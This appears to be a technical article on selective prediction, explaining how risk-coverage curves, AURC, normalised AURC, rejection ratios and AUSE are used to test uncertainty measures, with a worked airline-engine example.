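# Selective prediction as a test of uncertainty measures: what abstention benchmarks can and cannot show about reliability

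## What is selective prediction, and why use it to test uncertainty measures?

Selective prediction, also called abstention or prediction with a reject option, lets a model answer only some of its inputs and pass the rest on, usually to a person. The idea dates from the 1950s, when engineers building machines to read printed characters wanted a way to set the badly printed ones aside. Practitioners use it to lower the error rate of a working system. Researchers also use it to compare uncertainty measures, which are numbers that indicate how far off each prediction may be.

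Suppose an airline has a model that reads an engine's sensor data and predicts how many more flights the engine can make before it needs an overhaul. This is regression, since the output is a number. The prediction is typically off by ten flights on some engines and by fifty on others. The airline would like to act on the good predictions and send the doubtful engines to an inspector, who is slower and costs money. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) formalizes this arrangement with a regressor that predicts, a rejector that picks out the cases the regressor should not handle, and humans who handle those cases at a fixed cost per case.

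Such a system has three parts. The predictor $f$ uses the sensor readings $x$ to predict a number of flights. The uncertainty measure $u$ gives each engine a score, which is higher when the prediction is more doubtful. The threshold $\tau$ determines whether the model answers or the engine goes to the inspector. The model answers if $u(x) \le \tau$, and otherwise the inspector takes over. Separating these parts is useful because the airline can change one without changing the others. If it hires more inspectors, it can lower the threshold without retraining anything, and it can try two different uncertainty measures on the same predictor.

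Getting an uncertainty measure takes more work in regression than in classification. A classifier normally outputs a score for every class, and the highest score can serve as a rough confidence. A plain regressor outputs only a prediction, such as "140 flights". *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (2024) points out that regression has no clear counterpart to a confidence score unless the model outputs probabilities. Many methods therefore produce a distribution of possible outcomes, for instance by training several networks on the same task. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) separate the method that produces this distribution from the measure that condenses it into one number, and one method can be used with several measures.

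### The basic quantities

Two numbers describe how a selective system performs. Write $g(x) = 1$ where the model answers and $g(x) = 0$ where it abstains, and let $\ell$ be the loss, such as the squared error. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)\, g(X)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(X)]}.$$

Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs. If the model answers for 600 of 1,000 engines, coverage is 60%, and the predictions it would have made for the other 400 do not affect selective risk.

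"Coverage" has a second meaning in regression. Many models output a prediction interval, such as 120 to 160 flights, and statisticians use "coverage" for the share of true values that fall inside such intervals. "Interval coverage" is a clearer name for this share. A model can answer every input, which gives it 100% coverage in selective prediction, and still have only 50% interval coverage because its intervals miss half of the true values.

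What should the measure $u$ try to capture? For squared error there is an exact answer. Let $f^*(x)$ be the average remaining life of all engines with readings $x$, and $\sigma^2(x)$ the variance around that average. The expected loss of the prediction $f(x)$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(x))^2 \mid X = x\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f^*(x) - f(x)\big)^2.$$

The variance $\sigma^2(x)$ is the aleatoric uncertainty. Two engines with identical readings can still wear out at different times, and no model that has only those readings can predict the difference. The squared gap between $f^*(x)$ and $f(x)$ is the epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. It tends to be large for an engine type that was rare in the training data, and more data would shrink it. Their sum is the total uncertainty, which is the expected loss at $x$. However, Gillis and Trappenberg stress that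 the same variability may count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model class and the input features. If the airline adds a vibration sensor, for example, some of what looked like noise becomes predictable.

Calibration and proper scoring rules are alternatives to abstention for examining uncertainty. Uncertainty estimates are calibrated when they match the size of the errors that occur. For example, among engines with a stated variance of 400, the squared error should average about 400. A proper scoring rule is a loss for probabilistic forecasts that is lowest on average when the forecast equals the true distribution. One example is the logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability (or density) that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Both calibration and proper scoring rules depend on the size of the stated uncertainty. Selective prediction depends only on the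 order of the scores, so if every score is multiplied by ten, the same engines still go to the inspector first.

### Chow's rule

The theory starts with C. K. Chow's work on character recognition. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated recognition as a statistical decision problem in which the machine should minimise either its expected risk or its error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how errors and rejections trade off under the optimal rule. This rule rejects a character when the probability of its most likely class is below $1 - t$, where $t$ is the penalty for a rejection relative to the penalty for an error. With $t = 0.1$, the machine classifies a character only if its best guess is at least 90% likely to be right.

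Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, derived the version for squared loss. Suppose each abstention costs $\lambda$. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))^2\, g(X)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{P}(g(X) = 0).$$

Each input contributes to this total separately, so the best policy takes the option that adds less at every $x$. Abstaining adds $\lambda$. Answering adds the expected squared error, which has a minimum of $\sigma^2(x)$ when the prediction is $f^*(x)$. So the optimal system predicts $f^*(x)$ when $\sigma^2(x) \le \lambda$ and abstains otherwise.

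Only the noise appears in that condition because the ideal predictor has no epistemic uncertainty. An airline with an imperfect predictor should compare $\lambda$ with the whole expected loss, including both terms.

The cost $\lambda$ is hard to set because it must be in the units of the loss, which here are squared flights. Setting $\lambda$ to 900 means that the airline is indifferent between one inspection and a typical error of thirty flights, and few airlines measure costs that way. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, raise the same problem with a harder example, asking the reader to imagine setting the costs of disengaging an autopilot. Denis and colleagues add that a fixed $\lambda$ gives no control over how often the system abstains.

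The airline can avoid specifying a cost in two ways. It can fix the coverage, because it has inspectors for only 40% of its engines, and minimize the selective risk. Or it can fix the highest selective risk it will accept and maximize the coverage. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proves that these two formulations and the cost-based one lead to the same strategy, which is to use the best predictor and accept the inputs whose expected loss is below a threshold. Only the threshold differs. The paper also shows that a threshold on expected loss remains the right selection rule when the predictor is fixed and imperfect.

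Their proof is for finite sets of labels, but the reason carries over to regression. Suppose a system answers for one group of engines and rejects another, equally common group with a lower expected loss. Swapping the two groups would lower the selective risk without changing coverage, so the original system was not the best one for its coverage. If the airline had fixed the maximum risk instead, the swap would bring the risk below that maximum, and the system could answer for more engines. Any system that no swap can improve has a threshold on expected loss. For squared loss and a fixed rejection rate, Denis and colleagues prove the result directly, provided that $\sigma^2(X)$ varies continuously. If there are inspectors for 40% of the engines, the threshold is the value that 60% of the variances fall below. Finding it requires only sensor readings from further engines, not their true remaining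 lives.

For example, suppose the fleet has five equally common groups of engines, with expected squared errors of 100, 400, 900, 1,600 and 2,500.

| What the airline fixes | What it optimises | Engines the model answers for | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention cost of 1,000 | Lowest total of losses and abstention costs | The three easiest groups | 60% | 467 |
| Coverage of at least 60% | Lowest selective risk | The three easiest groups | 60% | 467 |
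| Selective risk of at most 500 | Highest coverage | The three easiest groups and one in eleven of the fourth | 62% | 500 |

The "one in eleven" in the bottom row appears because, when many inputs share exactly the same expected loss, the optimal rule may have to accept some of them at random. Franc and colleagues include this random choice in their solution, but it isn't needed when expected loss varies continuously. More important in practice, the system answers for some engines whose expected squared error is 1,600, even though the airline asked for a selective risk of at most 500. This can happen because selective risk is an average, and the easy engines lower it.

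The same kind of result holds when the prediction is a whole distribution rather than a single number. In *Distributional regression with reject option* (2025), an entropy function replaces the variance, and the threshold again depends on the permitted rejection rate.

### From a decision rule to a test

All of this assumes that we know the expected loss at every input, but in practice we can only estimate it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated class probabilities contain errors.

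For regression, Denis and colleagues give a formula for how much worse a system does than the optimal one when the penalty for abstaining is $\lambda$. The system loses the squared gap between $f$ and $f^*$ on every input it answers. It also loses $|\sigma^2(x) - \lambda|$ on every input where it answers and the optimal system abstains, or the reverse. A wrong decision about an engine whose variance is close to $\lambda$ therefore adds very little loss, while answering for a highly unpredictable engine adds a lot. The uncertainty measure governs these wrong decisions, so it would be useful to know how many a given measure causes.

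The measure can't be compared directly with the true uncertainty, because each engine wears out only once. Its record holds one remaining life for one set of readings, not the spread of lives that engines with those readings might have had. But the prediction error is known for every test engine, so the researcher can rank the engines by the measure, reject the most uncertain ones, and compute the average error of the rest. A doubtful prediction can turn out right by luck, but over thousands of engines, a measure that follows the expected loss should leave smaller errors than one that does not. The measure does not have to equal the expected loss. Franc and colleagues define a "proper uncertainty score" as one that preserves the ordering by expected loss, and show that this ordering is enough to build the optimal selection rule.

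Comparisons of this sort are older than deep learning. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, analysed a competition in which more than twenty-five organisations submitted classifications of handwritten digits with a confidence for each one. They rejected each system's least confident answers first and plotted the remaining error rate. One entry, which listed its rejections outright, seemed to reject far more efficiently than the others, but about 90% of the digits it rejected had labels that were not legal characters. The entrant had made the doubtful answers wrong on purpose, so that every such rejection removed a certain error. This raised the error rate before rejection but made the rejection process look very good. The result of an abstention test therefore depends on the predictor as well as on the measure.

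The modern vocabulary comes largely from El-Yaniv and Wiener, whose 2010 work on classification supplied the term "selective classifier" and the habit of plotting risk against coverage. In 2012 they turned to regression, where they found the reject option "only scarcely and anecdotally mentioned". Their method in *Pointwise Tracking the Optimal Regression Function* fits the best regressor to the training data, then considers all the others in its class that fit almost as well. It rejects any input on which one of these differs from the best by more than a set amount. This tests for epistemic uncertainty, so as the training set grows, the near-best regressors converge and coverage approaches 100%, even for engines whose remaining life is mostly noise. Chow's rule rejects those engines however much data there is. Both procedures are selective regression, but they can disagree completely about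 which engines to reject.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the approach to deep networks in 2017. In one experiment, a simple example of the abstention test, they kept a trained image classifier fixed and compared two confidence functions. One was the largest output of the network's final layer, and the other measured how much the output varied when the network was run repeatedly with random units switched off. The results were almost identical on two smaller image collections. On ImageNet, which is much larger, they differed. When the network answered 60% of the images, its error rate on those images was 10% with the largest-output score and more than 20% with the repeated runs. Geifman and El-Yaniv used only the largest-output score from then on.

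People draw two inferences from abstention tests. The first is that one measure is better than another, which requires a fair comparison, and the shared classifier largely provides it. The second is a much stronger claim, that a system which abstains well is reliable. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on selective prediction, presents abstention as a way to make machine learning more trustworthy in high-stakes use, and safety-critical applications are a standard motivation in this literature. Yet even the better of two measures may leave errors that no airline could accept, and the engines in next year's fleet may not resemble the ones in the test set.

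## How is a risk-coverage curve built and turned into a score?

Each threshold on an uncertainty measure gives one coverage and one selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots these pairs for all thresholds. The common scores are the area under one curve or the area between two curves.

### Building the curve

1. Run the predictor on all $n$ test inputs and compute the loss of each prediction.
2. Sort the inputs by uncertainty, the most certain first.
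3. Answer only the $k$ most certain inputs and record their mean loss. This is the selective risk at coverage $k/n$.
4. Repeat step 3 for every $k$ from 1 to $n$ and plot the results.

If $\ell_{(j)}$ is the loss on the $j$-th most certain input, the height of the curve at coverage $k/n$ is

$$r_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ell_{(j)}.$$

Suppose the airline tests its model on five engines, a to e, and the predictions are off by 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 flights. The squared errors are 0, 1, 1, 4 and 9. From most to least certain, measure P ranks the engines d, a, b, c, e, and measure Q ranks them a, b, e, c, d. With P, the model first answers for d alone, so the selective risk is 4. Adding engine a lowers it to $(4+0)/2 = 2$, adding b lowers it to $(4+0+1)/3 = 1.667$, and so on.

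| Coverage | Selective risk, P | Selective risk, Q | Oracle ordering | Random ordering, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 60% | 1.667 | 3.333 | 0.667 | 3 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean of the column | 2.433 | 1.917 | 1.133 | 3 |

The oracle ordering sorts the engines by their actual losses, which are known only after the engines wear out. A random ordering gives a flat line on average, because a randomly chosen group of engines has the same expected mean loss as the whole set. All the curves meet at 100% coverage because every ordering then includes all the engines.

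Rejecting more inputs does not always lower selective risk. P's selective risk falls from 3 to 1.5 when the model drops engine e, but then climbs to 4 as the model drops the well-predicted engines and keeps d. Real classifiers can behave this way too. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) plots risk-coverage curves for three image classifiers, with the largest output probability as the confidence score. One reaches a 2% error rate at 61.9% coverage and another at 36.2%. The third never gets below 5%, and at low coverage its error rate rises as it rejects more. With a different confidence score, the same classifier reached 2% at 55.3% coverage.

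Step 2 doesn't determine the order of inputs with tied scores, so a rule is needed. Franc and colleagues break ties by position in the data set. This is harmless if the data are shuffled, but if the easy inputs come first, a measure that gives every input the same score will look informative. The estimator in Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, accepts tied inputs together, so a measure that scores all inputs equally gets exactly the full-coverage risk.

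### The area under the curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC, is the mean of its heights:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k.$$

Lower is better. The bottom row of the table gives the AURC of each ordering, so Q beats P by 1.917 to 2.433.

Franc and colleagues show that AURC estimates the expected selective risk when the target coverage is drawn uniformly at random. For the airline, this would mean choosing at random each morning, with equal probability, whether the model should answer for 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the engines.

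An airline with inspectors for 40% of its engines needs 60% coverage every morning. At that coverage, P has a selective risk of 1.667 and Q has 3.333, so the airline should choose P, although Q has the better AURC. Q has the better average because its risk is much lower at 20% and 40% coverage. Cattelan and Silva note that when two curves cross, the better choice depends on the operating point, which AURC cannot capture.

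The same number is also a weighted average of the individual losses. The most certain input enters every one of the $n$ means, while the least certain enters only the last. Collecting terms, the input in position $j$ gets the weight

$$w_j = \frac{1}{j} + \frac{1}{j+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\ell_{(j)}.$$

For five engines, the weights are 2.283, 1.283, 0.783, 0.45 and 0.2. Zhou and colleagues, who derive this form, point out that the weights average to one, so AURC redistributes the ordinary risk across the inputs. An error on the most certain engine counts more than eleven times as much as the same error on the least certain. Engine d, which P ranks first, contributes 1.827 of P's 2.433, even though e has a much larger error. In a very large test set, the weight approaches $-\ln q$ for an input that is less certain than a fraction $q$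 of the others. This limit is 4.6 at the first percentile and 0.69 at the median.

This form is quick to compute because it needs only one sort and one pass over the losses. Zhou and colleagues also show that the usual estimator is biased in small samples, though the bias disappears as the test set grows.

### Excess and normalised AURC

AURC depends on how good the predictor is, which makes it hard to compare across problems. Cattelan and Silva note that an AURC of 0.05 could come from a perfect confidence score on a classifier that makes many mistakes, or from a random confidence score on a classifier with a 5% error rate.

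Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, subtract the part that even the oracle ordering cannot avoid:

$$\text{excess AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}.$$

A lower excess is again better, and zero means that the measure sorts the inputs as well as the oracle does. The excess is 1.300 for P and 0.783 for Q. For classification, the oracle's AURC depends only on the error rate $r$, because the oracle rejects every mistake first. Geifman and colleagues approximate it as $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$. In their example, an image classifier has an error rate of about 29%, so the oracle's AURC is 0.048 and its selective risk is zero at every coverage up to 71%.

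Geifman and colleagues call the excess a unitless measure. This is right for error rates, but with squared error the excess is in squared flights, and if the airline counted pairs of flights instead, it would shrink to a quarter. Even in classification it remains sensitive to the error rate. Cattelan and Silva therefore divide by the excess of a random ordering:

$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}}.$$

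The random ordering's AURC is the mean loss over all inputs, which is 3 here. P scores $1.300/1.867 = 0.696$ and Q scores $0.783/1.867 = 0.420$, so P closes 30% of the gap between random and oracle, and Q closes 58%. The score can exceed 1, as it does when the five engines are sorted from the worst prediction to the best, which gives 2.28.

Cattelan and Silva report a value of 0.44 for the classifier whose error rate never fell below 5%, and 0.17 after they replaced its confidence score. They consider differences below 0.003 too small to see on a plot of the curve.

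### The prediction rejection ratio

Research on language models and speech often uses the prediction rejection ratio. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) defines it as the area between the measure's curve and the random one, divided by the area between the oracle's curve and the random one. Optimal rejection scores 1 and random rejection scores 0. The paper calls measures with a negative ratio "perverse" because they are higher for accurate predictions than for errors.

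If the curves show the mean loss of the answered inputs, the ratio contains the same information as normalised AURC:

$$\frac{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}} = 1 - \text{normalised AURC}.$$

This gives 0.304 for P and 0.580 for Q. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a toolkit for testing uncertainty measures on language models, uses this version, and so does *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026). Both average a quality score instead of a loss, so their curves should rise as the rejection rate increases.

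Other papers use the same name for a different calculation. In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019), an oracle supplies the correct answer for each rejected input, and the curve shows the error over all inputs, including the corrected ones. Random rejection then gives a straight line falling to zero, because each correction removes the same share of the error on average. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) also describes a falling line for random rejection and contrasts it with the flat line that random rejection gives on an ordinary accuracy-rejection curve.

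In the five-engine example, this means dividing each running total by 5 instead of by $k$. P's heights become 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 3, and Q's become 0, 0.2, 2, 2.2 and 3. The ratio is now 0.524 for P and 0.381 for Q, so P scores better. These heights are the generalised risk, and the area under them is the AUGRC.

The range of rejection rates also varies. *ReDAct* (2026), which studies when a language-model agent should defer, computes the ratio only up to 50% rejection so that excessive rejection cannot inflate the quality measure. If we keep only the points at 60%, 80% and 100% coverage and go back to the mean loss of the answered engines, P scores 0.739 and Q scores −0.022, which is slightly worse than random.

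Papers also differ in smaller conventions. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) evaluates the curve at 101 rejection rates, sets the quality of an empty set of answers to one, and estimates the random baseline from 1,000 shuffles. Readers therefore can't compare rejection ratios from two papers without checking how each was computed.

### Sparsification curves and AUSE

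In computer vision, a version of the risk-coverage curve is called a sparsification curve. It is used in optical flow, a regression task that estimates how far each pixel moves between two video frames and so produces a very large number of predictions per image. Researchers remove the pixels with the highest uncertainty and plot the mean error of the rest against the fraction removed. Since coverage is the fraction kept, this is a risk-coverage curve with the horizontal axis reversed.

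Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow*, introduced the area under the sparsification error, or AUSE, where the sparsification error is the gap between the measure's curve and the oracle's. They described it only in words. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, supplied a formula, which in the notation used here is

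$$\text{AUSE} = \int_0^1 \frac{R_u(\alpha) - R_{\text{oracle}}(\alpha)}{R(0)}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of inputs removed, $R_u(\alpha)$ is the mean error on the remaining inputs after removing those the measure ranks as most uncertain, and $R(0)$ is the mean error before any removal. A lower AUSE is better. With a finite test set, a sum replaces the integral, and AUSE becomes the excess AURC divided by the full-coverage loss.

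Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues use absolute errors, which gives 0.405 for P and 0.131 for Q. The table below uses squared errors throughout so that AUSE is comparable with the other scores.

| Score | Better | P | Q | Oracle ordering | Random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | Lower | 2.433 | 1.917 | 1.133 | 3 |
| Excess AURC | Lower | 1.300 | 0.783 | 0 | 1.867 |
| Normalised AURC | Lower | 0.696 | 0.420 | 0 | 1 |
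| Rejection ratio (mean loss of answered inputs) | Higher | 0.304 | 0.580 | 1 | 0 |
| AUSE (squared errors) | Lower | 0.433 | 0.261 | 0 | 0.622 |

When the predictor, test set and loss are fixed, the scores in all five rows always rank the uncertainty measures the same way, because each score is AURC after a shift and a rescaling. The rankings can differ when the predictors or test sets differ. A random ordering has an AUSE of 0.622 here but would have a different one on other data, so an AUSE of 0.4 can't be judged without knowing the value for a random ordering on the same data.

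AUSE is still used, for example in *U²Flow* (2026), an optical flow method that reports it together with a rank correlation between uncertainty and error. On driving scenes, U²Flow's curve crosses that of a competitor, PDC-Net+. PDC-Net+ is slightly better when few pixels have been removed, but U²Flow is closer to the oracle over a wider range.

### Which ordering counts as the best?

The oracle sorts the inputs by their actual losses on the test set, which depend partly on luck. If an engine with a highly unpredictable lifespan happens to last exactly as long as predicted, the oracle puts it first, although nothing in the sensor readings could have justified that rank. An alternative reference sorts the inputs by their true expected loss. An uncertainty measure could match this ordering in principle, but researchers rarely know the true expected losses.

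The literature uses both expected and realized loss to define the ideal ordering. Geifman and colleagues, for example, define an ideal confidence score by the probability of a mistake, which is an expected loss, but compute excess AURC against the ordering that is optimal "in hindsight", when the actual mistakes are known.

Suppose that the true expected squared errors are 1 for a, 2 for b, 3 for e, 4 for c and 5 for d. Measure Q sorts the engines in this order, so it ranks them perfectly by expected error. It still has a normalised AURC of 0.420 against the actual losses, because engine e had an expected squared error of 3 and an actual one of 9, which is unlikely but not extraordinary.

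If we use the expected losses instead, Q has an AURC of 2, which is the best possible, and a normalised AURC of 0. P has an AURC of 3.333, worse than the 3 of a random ordering, and a normalised AURC of 1.333. So P's apparent advantage over a random ordering on the actual losses was also luck.

A larger test set solves only part of this problem. As the test set grows, chance differences between actual and expected losses average out, so a given measure's AURC approaches the value computed from expected losses. But the oracle orders inputs by actual loss, so its ordering still reflects the chance variation in each input's loss. A gap therefore remains between the oracle and a perfect measure, which orders inputs by expected loss.

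Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data, where they knew the true distribution. They drew 1,000 test points from a curve with added noise and computed the AUSE of the true distribution and of two trained models. One was an ensemble of five networks, and the other was an energy-based model, which learns a score for every possible outcome.

| Noise | True distribution | Ensemble | Energy-based model |
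|---|---|---|---|
| Same size everywhere | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.571 |
| Size varies with the input | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.242 |

Even the true distribution's score is far from zero. With constant noise, every input has the same expected loss, so inputs can't be ranked by it, and the true distribution's 0.592 is essentially the score of a random ordering. The energy-based model's lower score of 0.571 can't come from better knowledge of the noise. When the noise varies, the true distribution scores 0.231, which is much closer to the oracle and about as good as any measure could get on those data.

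The gap nearly vanishes if the losses are predictable. In another of their data sets, each outcome lies on one of two branches with equal probability. The ensemble predicts the midpoint, so it is almost always wrong, but the size of its error depends on the input in a regular way, and its AUSE is 0.007. The energy-based model learns both branches and predicts one of them, so its error depends on which branch the outcome lies on, and its AUSE is 0.582. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues conclude that AUSE can show which model has the better uncertainty estimates but not how good those estimates are.

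In *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, a 2022 working paper from computational chemistry, Pernot argues for dropping the oracle when the uncertainty is a standard deviation. The oracle is based on the assumption that every error is exactly as large as its stated uncertainty, but with a valid standard deviation, highly uncertain inputs can still have small errors. Pernot instead draws an artificial error for each input from a distribution with the stated standard deviation, builds a curve from these errors, and repeats the process until the average curve is stable. This average is the new reference. On 1,000 synthetic errors that followed their stated uncertainties, the observed curve matched the new reference, while the oracle's curve fell to zero. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) also advises strongly against the oracle for such measures.

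Pernot's reference is the curve to expect if the stated uncertainties are correct. It is not the best achievable curve, since even a measure with incorrect values produces its own reference. Finding the best achievable curve requires the true expected losses, or a good approximation of them. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, approximate them using data sets that several people labelled independently, treating the spread of labels for each input as the true distribution. Their normalised AURC uses the same formula as Cattelan and Silva's, but ordering inputs by expected loss gives a score of zero. A measure that scores 0.2 on their scale could therefore still improve, while one that scores 0.2 on Cattelan and Silva's may already be as good as any measure can be.

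## Which kind of uncertainty does the test reward?

The abstention test rewards a measure for ordering inputs by their expected loss. For squared loss, the expected loss is the total uncertainty, so a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty can get a poor score.

### Why the best order follows the expected loss

Suppose that a measure puts $n$ test engines in order before anyone knows how long they will last. Let $c_{(j)}$ be the expected loss of the engine in position $j$, counting from the most certain. AURC is an average of the losses with the weights $w_j$ derived earlier, so its expected value is the same weighted average of the expected losses:

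$$\mathbb{E}[\text{AURC}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\, c_{(j)}.$$

Now take two neighbours, in positions $j$ and $j+1$, and suppose that the one in position $j$ has the higher expected loss. If they trade places, only one point on the curve moves, the selective risk at coverage $j/n$, because every other group of answered engines keeps the same members. The two weights differ by $1/j$, so the trade lowers the expected AURC by

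$$\frac{c_{(j)} - c_{(j+1)}}{j\,n}.$$

Any order that doesn't run from the lowest expected loss to the highest contains a pair with the higher loss first, so swapping that pair can improve it. Apart from ties, the sorted order is the only one that no swap can improve, so it is the best.

Measure P from the five-engine example ranks the engines d, a, b, c, e, with expected squared errors of 5, 1, 2, 4 and 3 respectively. Its expected AURC is 3.333. Swapping d and a lowers this by $(5-1)/(1 \times 5) = 0.8$, to 2.533. Four more swaps sort the list and lower the expected AURC to 2.

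The sorted order is also the best at every coverage, as the earlier swap between groups of engines showed. AURC and AUGRC therefore have the same ideal ordering, although they can rank two imperfect measures differently.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) prove the result in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* using the rearrangement inequality, which states that a sum of products of paired terms from two lists is smallest when one list rises as the other falls. The weights $w_j$ fall with $j$, so the sum is smallest when the expected losses rise with $j$.

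### Noise and model error count equally

The expected squared error at $x$ is the sum of an aleatoric part, $A(x) = \sigma^2(x)$, and an epistemic part, $E(x) = \big(f^*(x) - f(x)\big)^2$. Squaring the error, $\big(Y - f^*(x)\big) + \big(f^*(x) - f(x)\big)$, also produces a cross term, which averages to zero because $f^*(x)$ is the mean of $Y$ at $x$. One unit of either part raises the expected loss by one unit, so a measure does not score better on the test for distinguishing between them.

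Other losses can also be split, but the parts take different forms. For absolute error the best prediction is the median, and Paplhám and colleagues derive the extra loss from predicting anything else. With a continuous outcome, it is twice the expected distance between the prediction and the outcome, where the distance counts as zero unless the outcome falls between the prediction and the true median. Suppose the airline's prediction is ten flights above the true median. If 30% of such engines fail within those ten flights, spread evenly, the extra loss is $2 \times 0.3 \times 5 = 3$ flights. If only 2% do, it is 0.2 flights. For squared error, the extra loss depends only on the prediction's distance from the true mean.

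### Task loss and uncertainty loss

The ideal order depends on the loss, so a measure that suits one loss may not suit another. Hofman and colleagues therefore distinguish two losses. The task loss scores the predictions and so determines the height of the risk-coverage curve. The uncertainty loss is used to derive the uncertainty measure. In practice the two often differ, for instance when a paper plots the error rate but ranks the inputs by entropy, which comes from the log loss.

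Their method for deriving a measure starts with several models of the same task, such as the trees of a random forest, each of which outputs class probabilities. The system predicts the average of these probabilities. The total uncertainty is the expected loss of this average prediction when one model is treated as the truth, averaged over all the models. The aleatoric uncertainty is the same average, but with the system predicting from the true model each time. The epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, which is how much the system could expect to reduce its loss by learning which model is right.

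Hofman and colleagues apply the recipe to three losses. For the log loss, or logarithmic score, the total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. The Brier loss adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With this loss, the total uncertainty is one minus the sum of the average prediction's squared probabilities. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, and it gives a total uncertainty of one minus the average prediction's largest probability.

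These can disagree about which input is more uncertain. Consider two average predictions over three classes:

| Average prediction | Total, log | Total, Brier | Total, zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

If the probabilities are right, the model will be right 60% of the time on the input in the bottom row and 50% of the time on the other. A system that minimises its error rate should answer the bottom one first, but entropy puts it last. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, notes that this can't happen with only two classes, because the three totals then always give the same order. The paper also explains that the choice hardly matters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, because the two most likely classes there share 98.9% of the probability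 on average.

Hofman and colleagues tested the idea with random forests of 20 trees on two tabular datasets, CoverType (types of forest cover) and Poker Hand. In each of three runs, they ranked 10,000 test inputs and computed the area under the loss-rejection curve, which is another name for AURC. In the table, "matched" means that the uncertainty loss equals the task loss.

| Data and task loss | Total, log | Total, Brier | Total, zero-one | Aleatoric, matched | Epistemic, matched |
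|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoverType, log | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 1.047 |
| CoverType, Brier | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.356 | 0.368 | 0.412 |
| CoverType, zero-one | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 | 0.225 | 0.233 |
| Poker Hand, log | 0.736 | 0.734 | 0.764 | 0.925 | 0.884 |
| Poker Hand, Brier | 0.295 | 0.286 | 0.290 | 0.366 | 0.363 |
| Poker Hand, zero-one | 0.171 | 0.159 | 0.156 | 0.236 | 0.193 |

They conclude that selective prediction should use total uncertainty derived from the task loss. The evidence is stronger for using total uncertainty than for matching it to the loss. In every row, the matched total beats both of its components, by wide margins on Poker Hand. The case for matching the loss rests mostly on the theory. The matched total has the lowest value in only three of the six rows, and in the other three a different total beats it by 0.001 or 0.002, which is less than the variation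 between runs. Matching clearly helps in one row, CoverType with zero-one loss, where the matched total scores 0.204 and entropy scores 0.234. Entropy does no better there than the matched epistemic measure.

This is compatible with the proof, because the proof concerns the true expected loss, while the recipe replaces the truth with a forest's estimates. Hofman and colleagues warn that poor estimates make the ranking less clear.

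Their experiments are all in classification, and they leave regression to future work. The same mismatch can arise in regression. Suppose the prediction for one type of engine is exact 99% of the time and off by 100 flights in the remaining 1%, while for another type it is always off by 5 flights. The expected squared errors are 100 and 25, but the expected absolute errors are 1 and 5. Ranking by variance would send the type with the rare large errors to the inspector first. If the airline scores its model by mean absolute error, the other type should go first.

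### What happens to a perfect epistemic measure

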